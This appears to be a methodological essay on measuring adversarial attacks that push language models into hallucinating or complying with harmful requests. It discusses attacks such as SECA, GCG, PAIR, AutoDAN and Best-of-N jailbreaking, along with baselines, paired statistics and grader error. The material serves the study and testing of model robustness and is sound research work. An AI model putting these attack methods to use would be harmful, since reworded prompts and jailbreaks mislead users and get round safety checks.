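GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models from 2025, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they still failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Across the 13 models tested, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly.

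The models also recalled fewer answers when a question was reversed. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first concert there. When given options, though, the models chose the right one just as well on reversed questions as on direct ones. They had stored the facts but had trouble recalling them when an open question reversed the wording.

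These results make missing knowledge a less likely explanation when a leading model fails on a well-documented fact. They also make it less significant that the model "had the knowledge", because ordinary questions fail to draw out much of what such a model has stored. If an attacker reverses the direction of a question about Oasis, the model may fail for a reason unrelated to the attacker's skill.

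A fair knowledge test therefore has to match the attack. If the attack uses open questions, a right answer to a multiple-choice version doesn't sufficiently show that the model knew the answer, and a model that reasoned before answering in the test should be able to reason under attack. It also makes sense to vary the question and require a right answer every time. Simhi and colleagues required every answer to be right but used one wording, while Calderon and colleagues used four questions but accepted a bare majority of right answers to each.

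Calderon and colleagues say that a model knows a fact only if it can answer correctly across a range of equivalent wordings. But if that range included every possible wording, no attack could reveal fragile knowledge, because the first successful attack would show that the model had never known the answer. By their standard, many HK+ errors would be failures to recall a fact that the model has stored but doesn't know. The disagreement is mostly about the word "know", and a tester can avoid it by choosing a set of ordinary wordings in advance, requiring reliable answers to all of them, and attacking only with other wordings.

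## Errors the model would have made without the attack

Models sometimes change their answers when nobody is attacking them. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) describes how the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID. The models answered many of the questions reliably, but in a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

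A handful of cases is too few to estimate a rate, and an answer might change over ten weeks not only by chance but also because a company updated its model or a chatbot found different search results. Whatever the cause, a researcher who tried the rewording on a day when the model got the answer wrong, and the original question on a day when it got it right, would blame the rewording for the error. The simplest precaution is to put both wordings to the model in the same session, in shuffled order.

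Even the best current models make occasional errors on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when a task counted as correct only if the model got every repeat and every close variant right. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, so these figures are a weaker guide to text-only questions.

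When an attack gives a model many chances to fail, some of its failures will be errors it would have made anyway. To find out what the adversarial wording adds, researchers have to measure how often the model fails without it under the same conditions.

### Thirty chances to slip

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly on 2 percent of tries, whatever the wording. It has about a 45 percent chance of making at least one error in 30 independent tries, by the best-of-K formula 1 − (1 − p)^K with p = 0.02 and K = 30. An attack that makes 30 tries per question would therefore succeed on nearly half of such questions, even if it had no effect on the error rate.

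The formula applies to one question at a time, and putting an average error rate into it can give the wrong result. For example, two models can each fail on 10 percent of single tries but have very different best-of-30 rates. If one always fails on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest, its best-of-30 rate is also 10 percent. If the other fails 10 percent of the time on every question, its best-of-30 rate is 96 percent.

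Chouldechova and colleagues repeated a jailbreak experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, collecting 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests, but gave a small chance to more requests that had almost none at lower temperatures. Over 49 tries, those small chances turned into successes. A baseline therefore needs the same temperature and number of tries as the attack.

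They also asked Llama 2 7B 160 unchanged requests, 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer succeeded. An earlier study had used the same requests to compare 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries. Its best method reached 88 percent on this model, against a baseline of 31 percent, but the study had tried the unchanged requests only once. The two studies used different judges, so 83 and 88 percent aren't strictly comparable. Even so, most of that method's apparent advantage could have come from the extra tries.

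Some successes from repeated sampling may not be real failures of the model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100 percent of the time when the grader checked only for refusal phrases. A stricter grader put the rate at 50 percent, and an informal manual review put it at 42 percent. The paper leaves open whether repeated sampling reveals a model's tendency to comply or produces more incoherent answers that the grader counts as successes. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

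### SECA against the unaltered questions

The table compares SECA and GCG with Liang and colleagues' baseline of thirty tries at the unaltered questions. It gives the percentage of questions with at least one scored failure.

| Target model | Unaltered questions | SECA | SECA's excess, in points | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.20 | 80.29 | 32 | 6.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.52 | 81.24 | 18 | 9.86 |
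| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.19 | 36.86 | 27 | 0.57 |

Because GCG is slow, Liang and colleagues made this comparison on subsets of 218 questions instead of the full 347. If the two rates are treated as independent, the published standard deviations imply a margin of about 7 points either way on each excess, so all three excesses are clearly above zero. The two Llama models reach similar rates under SECA, but much more of the larger model's rate occurs without any attack.

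GCG's rates are far below the baseline because, as Liang and colleagues explain, it starts with a gibberish ending and its later changes never make up for the damage. SECA starts from the original question and accepts only rewordings that score higher, so it can't fall below the original on its own score. If GCG had kept the original question whenever that scored best, it should have done about as well as the baseline. Its low rates are evidence that it searched poorly, not that the model resists gibberish.

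The size of the drop is still odd, because taken literally it means that a string of nonsense made Llama-3.2-3B much better at exam questions. The definition of success may partly explain this, since a response that remarked on the strange characters instead of choosing an option wouldn't count as a failure.

The excess also depends on the number of tries. The next table averages Liang and colleagues' rates for one, ten and thirty tries over the 16 subjects. The rate for the unaltered questions is before each arrow, and the rate for SECA's prompts is after it. The figures for thirty tries differ somewhat from those above because the sets of questions differ.

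| Target model | One try (%) | Ten tries (%) | Thirty tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 → 23 | 26 → 65 | 47 → 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 → 29 | 34 → 70 | 56 → 83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 → 17 | 3 → 26 | 7 → 33 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0 → 18 | 1 → 25 | 1 → 28 |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the excess is 19 points with one try, 39 with ten and 34 with thirty. Each figure describes a different test, so none is the true effect of the wording. With enough tries, the baseline gets so high that it can hide an effect. On mathematics questions, SECA raised Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate on a single try from 8 to 30 percent. With thirty tries, the rate was 73 percent on the unaltered questions and 70 percent on SECA's, so someone who saw only the thirty-try results would conclude that the attack had failed.

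The GPT-4o-Mini results are the clearest evidence that SECA's prompts do more than find errors the model would have made anyway. Thirty tries at each unaltered question produced a scored failure on about 1 percent of the questions, while a single try at each of SECA's prompts produced one on 18 percent.

Liang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a smaller set of questions, and its rates hardly changed with more tries. In psychology, SECA's rate was 20 percent with one, ten or thirty tries. Apparently the model consistently got about one question in five wrong and the rest right. Random errors would have raised the rate as the number of tries grew, so sampling isn't the cause. But the same pattern would appear if the attack had changed the meaning of some questions and the checker had missed it. When failures are this consistent, researchers should check the meaning of the prompt before they conclude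 that the model's knowledge is fragile.

With Llama-3.2-3B, SECA's success rate rises from 23 percent with one try to 81 percent with thirty, so on many of the questions counted as successes, the model must still answer the adversarial wording correctly most of the time.

### One wording against many

The unaltered question is a fair baseline for the number of tries, but it is only one wording, while SECA's search can choose from up to 270. Some of those would cause more errors than the original even if nobody had been looking for failures, because ordinary rewordings also differ in difficulty. Faghih and colleagues found that answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording.

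Suppose that a model errs 1 percent of the time on nine out of ten ordinary wordings of a question, and 60 percent of the time on the tenth. If the original question uses one of the nine easy wordings, asking it thirty times produces at least one error 26 percent of the time. If thirty people instead each ask the question once in their own words, the average error rate is 6.9 percent, and the chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer is 88 percent. A comparison with the original question would therefore show an excess of 62 percentage points, even though nobody searched for a wording that causes errors.

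A neutral paraphrase control directly measures how often the model would have made errors without the attack. A person or a model rewords each question without seeing how the target model responds, and the researchers test those rewordings with the same number of tries as the attack. The control and the attack should ideally use the same proposer and equivalence checker. SECA's rewordings tend to be longer than the original questions and use a wider vocabulary, so short, plain paraphrases would differ from them in style as well as in how they were chosen.

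How to use the thirty tries depends on what the researchers want to know. Asking one randomly chosen paraphrase thirty times shows whether the adversarial wording is worse than a typical one. Asking thirty paraphrases once each shows how often ordinary variation in wording alone would expose an error. To test whether a clever search improves on ordinary paraphrasing, researchers can generate as many neutral paraphrases as the attack did and pick the worst. For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues similarly recommend repeated sampling as the minimum baseline, and a method that randomly changes the prompt on each try as a stronger one.

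If an attack does no better than the worst of many neutral paraphrases, its search has added nothing. The model may still have a serious weakness. In the example, one ordinary wording in ten leads to an error most of the time, and users would come across that wording without an attacker's help. The result would undermine claims about the attack's power, which are easy to confuse with claims about the model's weakness because the same percentage is usually used to support both.

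### Why the worst prompt improves on a rerun

An attack that selects prompts by looking at sampled answers will partly select for chance errors. For example, an attacker might collect ten answers to each of 100 equivalent rewordings of a question, when every rewording leads to a wrong answer 10 percent of the time. The worst rewording will most likely show four errors out of ten, so its error rate looks four times as high as it is. If the attacker sampled new answers to that rewording, about 10 percent would be wrong.

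This is regression to the mean, in which a measurement that is extreme partly by luck tends to be followed by a less extreme one. The effect is strongest when the attacker tries many prompts and collects few answers to each, which is also the way to run an attack that uses the fewest resources.

In *Dive into Ambiguity*, one wrong answer in twenty attempts counts as a successful attack. A model that erred on 1 percent of attempts, regardless of wording, would therefore fail on 18 percent of questions, which matches the random baseline's result against GPT-4.1. An error rate of 1.6 percent would match the guided search's 27 percent. The recorded successes were not necessarily errors of this kind. Asking each unaltered question twenty times and repeating the winning prompts would show whether they were.

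SECA largely avoids this problem because it ranks prompts by the probability of the wrong letter. The researchers sample the answers for the success rate later and don't use them to choose the prompt.

Other attacks need to be rerun with the winning prompt for each question fixed. The researchers sample new answers to both that prompt and the neutral paraphrases, then calculate the success rate from the new answers alone. If the control also involved picking the worst paraphrase, it needs to be rerun too.

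Using one model to pick an answer and another to judge it does not correct for the selection, because the judged answer is still the worst of hundreds. In the jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, one model picked the most harmful of 392 answers to each request and another judged it. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried this themselves, the success rate was only modestly lower than when the judge also picked the answer.

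Choosing questions that models have already got wrong can create the same illusion. Kelly and colleagues kept a draft question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. A question that every model gets wrong 1 percent of the time would still have an 18 percent chance of passing that filter. The filter is a sensible way to remove questions that are too easy, since the aim was to find tasks on which models are unreliable. But error rates on the questions that pass will overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, and the models will make fewer errors when they answer those questions again than they did during filtering.

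Testing an attack only on questions that a model first got right can make the attack look more effective than it is. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question in a set correctly. Researchers ask each question once, keep those it answers correctly and run an attack that changes nothing. The model will still get about 20 percent of the selected questions wrong. Many studies calculate an attack success rate on questions selected in this way. Unless the model answers deterministically, some of the drop in accuracy would have happened without the attack. Asking the selected questions again in their original wording would show how much.

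### Comparing results question by question

The researchers can compare fresh answers to the adversarial prompt and a neutral one on each question. Suppose they test 200 questions and collect one answer to each wording.

| | Right under attack | Wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under neutral wording | 130 | 40 | 170 |
| Wrong under neutral wording | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

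The attack's effect is usually reported as the share of questions the model got right under the neutral wording but wrong under attack, which here is 40 out of 170, or 24 percent. This figure leaves out the 12 questions that the model got wrong under the neutral wording and right under attack. Those 12 are a sign that some answers change for reasons other than the attack's harmful effect, and such changes will also account for some of the 40.

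The net effect counts changes in both directions. The model got 58 of 200 questions wrong under attack and 30 wrong under the neutral wording, so the attack added 28 errors, or 14 percentage points. This is the better measure because the usual success rate can be above zero even when the attack has no effect. If 12 answers had changed from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, the usual success rate would be 7 percent and the net effect would be zero.

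The McNemar test, a standard test for paired results with two possible outcomes, shows whether the net effect could be due to chance. It ignores the 148 questions on which both wordings gave the same result. If the attack made no difference, each of the other 52 would be equally likely to go either way, so about 26 would be wrong only under attack. With b = 40 and c = 12, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 28² / 52 = 15.1

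A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The exact version of the test, which treats the 52 questions as coin tosses, gives a probability of about 1 in 8,000 for a split at least this uneven, so the attack clearly has an effect in this example.

The test doesn't measure how much. For that, the researchers can calculate a standard error from the paired differences:

SE = √{[(b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²] / N}

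With N = 200, this gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 to 21 points. The data are therefore consistent with the attack raising the error rate by 7 points or by three times as much.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) used paired standard errors of this kind to compare models across many benchmarks. The paper separates two sources of noise. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. The first source was larger in most of the paired comparisons. Averaging several answers to each question reduces that noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions.

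On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between typical models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared different models, whereas an attack study compares two wordings for the same model, so the exact figures won't carry over. The method needs only two sets of results on the same questions.

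In an attack study, averaging means asking each question many times in both the original and the attack wording, then taking the difference between the two failure rates. A question might go from 2 percent wrong to 20 percent, which one answer to each wording would usually miss. If a study collects thirty answers to each of 200 questions, the researchers should calculate the standard error from the 200 differences. Treating the answers as 6,000 independent tests would make the result look far more certain than it is, because answers to the same question all depend on how hard that question is.

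Repeated answers also help identify which questions the attack affected. The single-answer table does not show which of the 40 errors were slips. If the adversarial wording of a question produces 25 errors in 30 fresh tries and the neutral wording produces none, slips are no longer a plausible explanation. The net figure can also understate the harm, because a rewording may make one question clearer and another more confusing. An average effect of 14 points could come from harm to 14 percent of the questions, or from harm to 20 percent and help for 6 percent.

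Pairing each adversarial prompt with a plain version doesn't correct for answers that are wrongly marked as errors because of the adversarial wording. If that wording changes the question, or leads to long answers that the grader tends to misjudge, the extra failures appear only in the adversarial results and count towards the attack's net effect.

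## What graders count as a hallucination and how they err

An attack success rate depends on what the researchers tell the grader to flag. Some definitions of hallucination cover refusals, incomplete answers and true statements that don't appear in a supplied document. Even a grader that follows such a definition perfectly can report a high hallucination rate for a model that invents very little. Graders also misapply their definitions, and an attack can produce answers that they misjudge more often.

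### Faithful to a document or true of the world

Sharma and colleagues tested whether models keep to a supplied document when an attacker rewords the question about it. The attacker couldn't change the document, and the model always received the right one, so a failed search couldn't explain a bad answer. They tested five small open models and five commercial ones, all with random sampling turned off. The table gives the ranges of the commercial models' results, from lowest to highest, under two attacks, PAIR and a version of SECA.

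| Question set | Faithful answers before the attack | PAIR success rate | SECA success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANAH-v2 (general topics) | 100% | 16–24% | 10–40% |
| FailSafeQA (long financial filings) | 94–100% | 12–24% | 16–51% |
| FaithEval (deliberately false documents) | 72–92% | 35–50% | 47–70% |

The highest success rate was against GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, where SECA cut the share of questions with a faithful answer from 72 to 22 percent. The paper reports 100 questions in each set, but every share of faithful answers for the commercial models is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests each set had 50. GPT-5-mini would then have gone from 36 faithful answers to 11. That fall is far too large to be chance, but a gap of a few points between two models could be.

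FaithEval uses documents that deliberately contradict common knowledge, and a model passes by repeating what the document claims. One document describes the tumour disease of Tasmanian devils as a non-infectious, cell-cycle disease. Under attack, MiniMax M2.1 called it a transmissible cancer that spreads by direct contact. The grader scored this as a hallucination, and therefore a success for the attack, although the answer is true and the attack's rewording had shifted the question towards biological classification.

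Fidelity to a document is still worth testing, because a lawyer who asks what a contract requires needs an answer based on that contract. But a FaithEval rate doesn't measure how often a model states falsehoods about the world, because a model that ignores a false document and answers correctly adds to the rate. The open models gave faithful answers to only 46 to 64 percent of these questions before any attack, so many of them were probably answering from what they had learned in training.

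Human annotators have trouble with the same boundary. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used 750 summaries that people had sorted into four groups. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the article or has no support. A "benign" one adds something true that the article doesn't mention. The annotators called unclear cases "questionable" and the rest "consistent". If only the unwanted kind counts, 53 percent of the summaries contain a hallucination. Including benign ones raises this to 64 percent, and including questionable ones as well raises it to 73 percent. The rates are high, and borderline cases are probably common, because automatic detectors often disagreed on the articles used. Even so, the 20-point range from the definition alone is larger than many published differences between models.

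### Failures in which the model invents nothing

Sharma and colleagues had a language model sort the attacks' successes by type. AutoDAN, the only new attack in the table, replaces words with synonyms. The figures are percentages of each attack's successes.

| Attack | Target models | Abstained | Unsupported content | Misread the document | Faulty inference | Didn't do the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
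| AutoDAN | Open | 45.5 | 9.1 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 9.1 |
| GCG | Open | 39.6 | 6.2 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 8.3 |
| PAIR | Open | 44.3 | 8.5 | 21.7 | 30.2 | 16.0 |
| SECA | Open | 56.4 | 5.9 | 21.3 | 17.6 | 12.2 |
| Suffix | Open | 33.2 | 8.9 | 21.9 | 23.9 | 27.1 |
| PAIR | Commercial | 23.4 | 19.6 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 13.1 |
| SECA | Commercial | 22.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 28.7 | 8.0 |

Between 22.7 and 56.4 percent of the successes involved abstention. Between 5.9 and 19.6 percent contained unsupported or fabricated content, which is what most people mean by hallucination. AutoDAN and GCG, like the version of SECA used on the open models, searched for prompts that would make the model write "Unable to answer", so their high shares of abstentions are expected. The other attacks had no such target phrase, but a fifth to nearly half of their successes still involved abstention, so rewording a question about a document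 evidently does make models abstain.

The classifier decided each label separately, so a reply could both abstain and misread the document. As a result, the five shares for PAIR on the open models add up to 121 percent. Subtracting the 44 percent of replies that abstained doesn't give the share that hallucinated, because many of the remaining 56 percent misread the document or reasoned badly without making anything up, and some of the abstaining replies had other faults as well.

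For SECA on the commercial models, the shares add up to only 81 percent, so at least 19 percent of its successes received no label. In those cases, the grader called the answer a hallucination, but the classifier found none of the five faults in it. The classifier may have missed a fault, the fault may have been of another kind, or the answer may have been fine. A person checking this experiment by hand should start with those cases.

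Whether a wrongful abstention is a hallucination depends on how literally one reads the reply. "Unable to answer based on given passages" is a false statement about the passages if they contain the answer, so it fits the definition of a faithfulness error. The grader's instructions are less clear, because they allow a good answer to say the document lacks enough information but don't cover the case where the document has it. In practice, users will look elsewhere after a wrongful abstention but may act on an invented figure.

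The published examples also include an omission. Before the attack, GPT-5-nano listed five subsidiaries of a bank holding company. Afterwards it listed three, all of them in the document. An incomplete list can mislead an investor, but it isn't fabrication. The attack still counted as a success, although the grader's five criteria cover unsupported claims, invented details, contradictions, overconfidence and unfaithful summaries, not completeness.

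### How rigid scoring creates errors

A fixed grading rule avoids arguments about borderline cases, but it can mark answers wrong that any reader would accept. Hua and colleagues show how much these errors can matter in an experiment that tested seven models with twelve prompt templates on six sets of questions. Three sets were multiple choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA), and three asked for written answers about stories, mathematics and facts.

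The rigid method for multiple choice compared the probabilities the model gave to each option and took the highest, without letting the model write an answer. This can go wrong when one template asks for "I have chosen option [choice]" and another numbers the options instead of lettering them, because an option's probability then depends on how the model is likely to begin its reply. With this scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 when a language model was the grader.

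Llama-2's standard deviation was 0.14 under rigid scoring and 0.018 with a language model as grader. Llama-2 dates from 2023, so the drop isn't explained by newer models having outgrown an old weakness either. Its average accuracy rose from 37 to 56 percent, so the rigid rule had been marking many correct answers wrong.

Carefully built rules can work well. For mathematics, Hua and colleagues used a rule that simplified expressions before comparing them, so that equivalent forms of an answer would match. The models' rankings were about as consistent across templates with this rule as with grading by a language model (the average correlation was 0.96 for both).

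The paper's human labels complicate its claim that scoring causes much of the sensitivity to prompts. Three students marked answers to 50 questions from each set under all twelve templates, with one model per set. Overall, 73 percent of questions got the same verdict every time, but the share was 86 percent for ARC-Challenge and 52 percent for GPQA. GPQA consists of very hard science questions, and Gemma-2 probably often had to guess.

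A standard deviation of 0.005 is compatible with these figures, even though Gemma-2 was also the model whose ARC-Challenge answers the students marked. A template that turns three right answers wrong and three wrong answers right leaves the average unchanged. An attacker, however, chooses a wording separately for each question and needs only the changes from right to wrong. By picking among these twelve ordinary templates, an attacker could have turned a right answer into a wrong one on up to 14 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions. A steady average is therefore reassuring when comparing models, but it is weak evidence of how well an attack would work.

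For written answers, many researchers have relied on word overlap. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. If P is the share of the answer's words in that sequence and R the share of the reference's words, the score is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Researchers often treat a score below 0.3 as a hallucination. Suppose a question asks for the wild progenitor of maize and the reference is "teosinte". The answer "The wild progenitor of maize is teosinte" has seven words, one of which matches, so P is 1/7, R is 1 and F is 0.25. The rule marks this correct answer as a hallucination. Any correct answer of six words or more fails against a one-word reference if only that word matches. But the wrong answer "about 900 years ago" scores 0.75 against the reference "about 9,000 years ago" and passes.

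In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had people check 200 short answers from a Mistral model. ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini, used as a grader, each flagged 96 percent of the answers that people called wrong. But people agreed with only 40 percent of ROUGE's flags, compared with 74 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample deliberately included cases on which the two methods disagreed, so these percentages aren't typical error rates. People also counted refusals as wrong.

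Length was a large part of the problem. Every answer over about 100 tokens scored below the threshold, whether or not it was accurate. If an adversarial rewording merely leads a model to reply in a paragraph instead of a word, a grader based on ROUGE will report a new hallucination. Janiak and colleagues also found that answers a language model graded as wrong tended to be longer. This makes the error harder to notice, because a grader that penalizes length will sometimes be right.

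### How well language models grade

Language models grade better than these rules, by a margin that depends on what they check. Their easiest task is comparing an answer with a reference. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the grader's agreement with the students' majority verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92 over all six sets. It was lowest, at 0.67, for questions about stories, where the students also agreed least with one another.

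Checking an answer against a document is harder. Sharma and colleagues compared their grader, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, with two human annotators on 150 examples. Kappa was 0.799 between the grader and the first annotator, 0.860 between the grader and the second, and 0.792 between the two annotators, so the grader did about as well as a third person would have. Agreement on whether questions were equivalent was lower. The grader caught every hallucination that the first annotator found and 94 percent of those the second found. The first annotator rejected 25 percent of the grader's flags, and the second rejected 13 percent. These figures imply that the grader wrongly flagged roughly 11 percent of the answers the first annotator accepted and 6 percent of those the second accepted.

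Other tests of faithfulness graders have been less encouraging. Tamber and colleagues tested a range of models and instructions on four collections of summaries that people had labelled. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinations caught and the share of good summaries passed, so guessing scores 50 percent. Without examples, no language model averaged more than 78 percent. On the set of difficult articles, the best reached 69 percent. Accuracy there rose to 84 percent when the grader could see human annotations of nine other summaries of the same article. The article was the same in both cases, so the improvement suggests that part of the difficulty was knowing what people would count as a hallucination. These graders date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones exist now.

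The wording of the grader's instructions also matters. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this in *JudgeSense*, partly in reply to Hua and colleagues, asking how sensitive a language model is as a grader if using one removes a benchmark's sensitivity to prompts. They asked 25 models whether each of 250 statements was true, using pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated one instruction unchanged to measure how often each model disagreed with itself anyway. On average, changing the wording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points more than repetition did. This extra loss was 11.4 points for Llama-3 8B and 1.6 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

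These models had no reference answer, which probably made their verdicts less stable than those in Hua and colleagues' experiment. Even so, an effect of 5.7 points is much smaller than the swings that rigid scoring produced, though it could matter when an attack adds only a few points to a baseline.

A high score on a test of hallucination detection can mislead. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) studied detectors that look for hallucinations, mostly using a model's internal states. It measured their success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

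Four of the paper's six test collections put ready-made right and wrong answers into the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a crude comparison of the words in the two answers scored 0.98 without using the model, because the false answers were worded differently from the true ones. One of the paper's detectors scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

Attack studies don't use detectors of this kind as graders, so the fall from 0.96 to 0.62 isn't an estimate of how badly their graders do. But a grader validated on prewritten falsehoods may likewise have learned to recognise how such falsehoods sound. Even free answers don't guarantee a valid test. The best detectors reached 0.91 on another collection, HaluBench, but the labels there came from an automatic grader, so the score shows how well the detectors predicted that grader's verdicts, not whether the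 verdicts were right.

### Grading answers produced by an attack

People usually validate graders on ordinary answers, but attacks produce strange ones. The best evidence on how graders handle these comes from jailbreak research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers that four open models gave to harmful requests, with and without attacks, and compared them with the verdicts of four widely used safety graders.

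On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did little better than chance. On answers to unattacked requests, one grader was 45 percent accurate when Llama-3.1-8B had written the answers and 58 percent accurate when a larger Gemma model had. Moving the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't help. Another grader's AUROC on Llama's answers was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

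To save effort, people labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which almost any grader gets right, so accuracy over all answers would have been much higher. The study also couldn't measure how many harmful answers that grader missed. But the flagged answers determine a success rate, and people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers, or 22 percent, to be harmful.

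False flags inflated the success rates of some attacks more than others. Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request and keeps the answer a grader rates worst, had the highest success rate in one comparison. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people upheld, Best-of-N fell to last. This correction is rough because it treats every success as resting on one flagged answer, but a drop that large is hard to dismiss. The researchers also found that people didn't consistently judge answers to be more harmful as the attacks progressed.

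Adding more graders didn't solve the problem. On some requests the four graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When three of them misjudged an answer, the fourth usually did too. Agreement among graders can therefore mean that they share a weakness.

This evidence concerns harmfulness, and the annotators rated whether a model had complied, not whether what it said was true. Grading faithfulness should be a more definite task because there is a document to check against. Sharma and colleagues' grader also agreed with people well above chance on 150 examples that included answers from all their attacks. Even so, a search guided by a grader collects the grader's mistakes, whatever the grader is meant to detect.

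### Correcting a measured rate

If researchers know how often a grader errs, they can work back from the measured rate to the true one. Two numbers describe the grader. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that it flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. The flags include real hallucinations that it caught and good answers that it got wrong:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

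Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Since nobody knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity in advance, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from answers that people have labelled.

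The best grader in Tamber and colleagues' study caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations (a sensitivity of 81.3 percent) and passed 176 of 203 consistent summaries (a specificity of 86.7 percent). These are realistic values, and the table shows what various measured rates would mean with such a grader.

| Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | Below zero |
| 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% |
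| 50% | 54% |
| 80% | 98% |

Grader errors make low hallucination rates look higher than they are and high rates look lower. When hallucinations are rare, most answers are good, so the grader has many chances to flag a good answer by mistake. When they are common, missed hallucinations outnumber these false flags. A true rate can't be negative, so if correcting for these errors gives a rate below zero, either chance variation in the sample caused it or the grader's specificity on these answers is higher than estimated.

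Correcting for grader error can increase the estimated effect of an attack. If the measured rate is 20 percent before an attack and 30 percent after it, the corrected rates are 10 and 25 percent, so the effect is 15 points rather than 10. This correction holds only if the grader has the same error rates on both sets of answers. If the attack makes good answers longer or odder, and the grader's specificity falls from 86.7 to 80 percent as a result, the measured rate rises from 20 to 26 percent even if the true rate stays at 10 percent.

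Sharma and colleagues' results hint at this. A grader that wrongly flags 6 to 11 percent of good answers should have flagged about 15 to 28 of the roughly 250 answers that the five commercial models gave to the unaltered ANAH-v2 questions, but theirs flagged none. Its mistakes must therefore have been concentrated on the more difficult documents or on the answers produced by attacks. If they were mostly on attacked answers, they were counted as successful attacks. The paper breaks down the grader's agreement with people by target model, but not by whether the answer came from an attack.

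These grading mistakes make little difference to GPT-5-mini's result on FaithEval, where the measured rate of unfaithful answers under attack was 78 percent. Correcting for the error rates implied by the first annotator's labels lowers the rate to 75 percent, and using the second annotator's labels raises it to 82 percent. Counting abstentions and departures from a false document as unfaithful affects the result far more. The same corrections would reduce a measured rate of 10 percent, such as GPT-5-chat's on ANAH-v2 after SECA, to about zero and 5 percent respectively.

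A correction is only as reliable as the human labels it is based on. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula becomes unstable when its denominator is small. No formula can therefore give reliable results for a grader that is close to guessing. For a grader with a balanced accuracy of 54 percent, about what the safety audit found, the denominator is 0.08, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes an error of more than twelve points in the corrected rate.

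The paper also warns that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on each. In the earlier example, two systems that both fail half the time had measured rates of 60 and 46 percent. Correcting each rate with the grader's sensitivity and specificity for that system gives 50 percent for both. If the first system's values are used for both, the second system's corrected rate is 27 percent.

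A measured rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined graders of AI agents that carry out transactions, concludes that a zero can't put any limit on the true rate without separate human labels. That is too strong if the grader misses hallucinations at random, because it would catch some in a large enough sample. But the conclusion is correct if the grader never recognises a particular kind of error, and a researcher without human labels can't tell which kind of grader they have.

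### False flags over many tries

Attack studies often count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of several answers to a question, so small error rates add up. If a grader wrongly flags 2 percent of good answers, the chance of at least one false flag in 30 independent tries is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 percent. A model that hallucinates 2 percent of the time has the same chance of producing at least one real hallucination in 30 tries.

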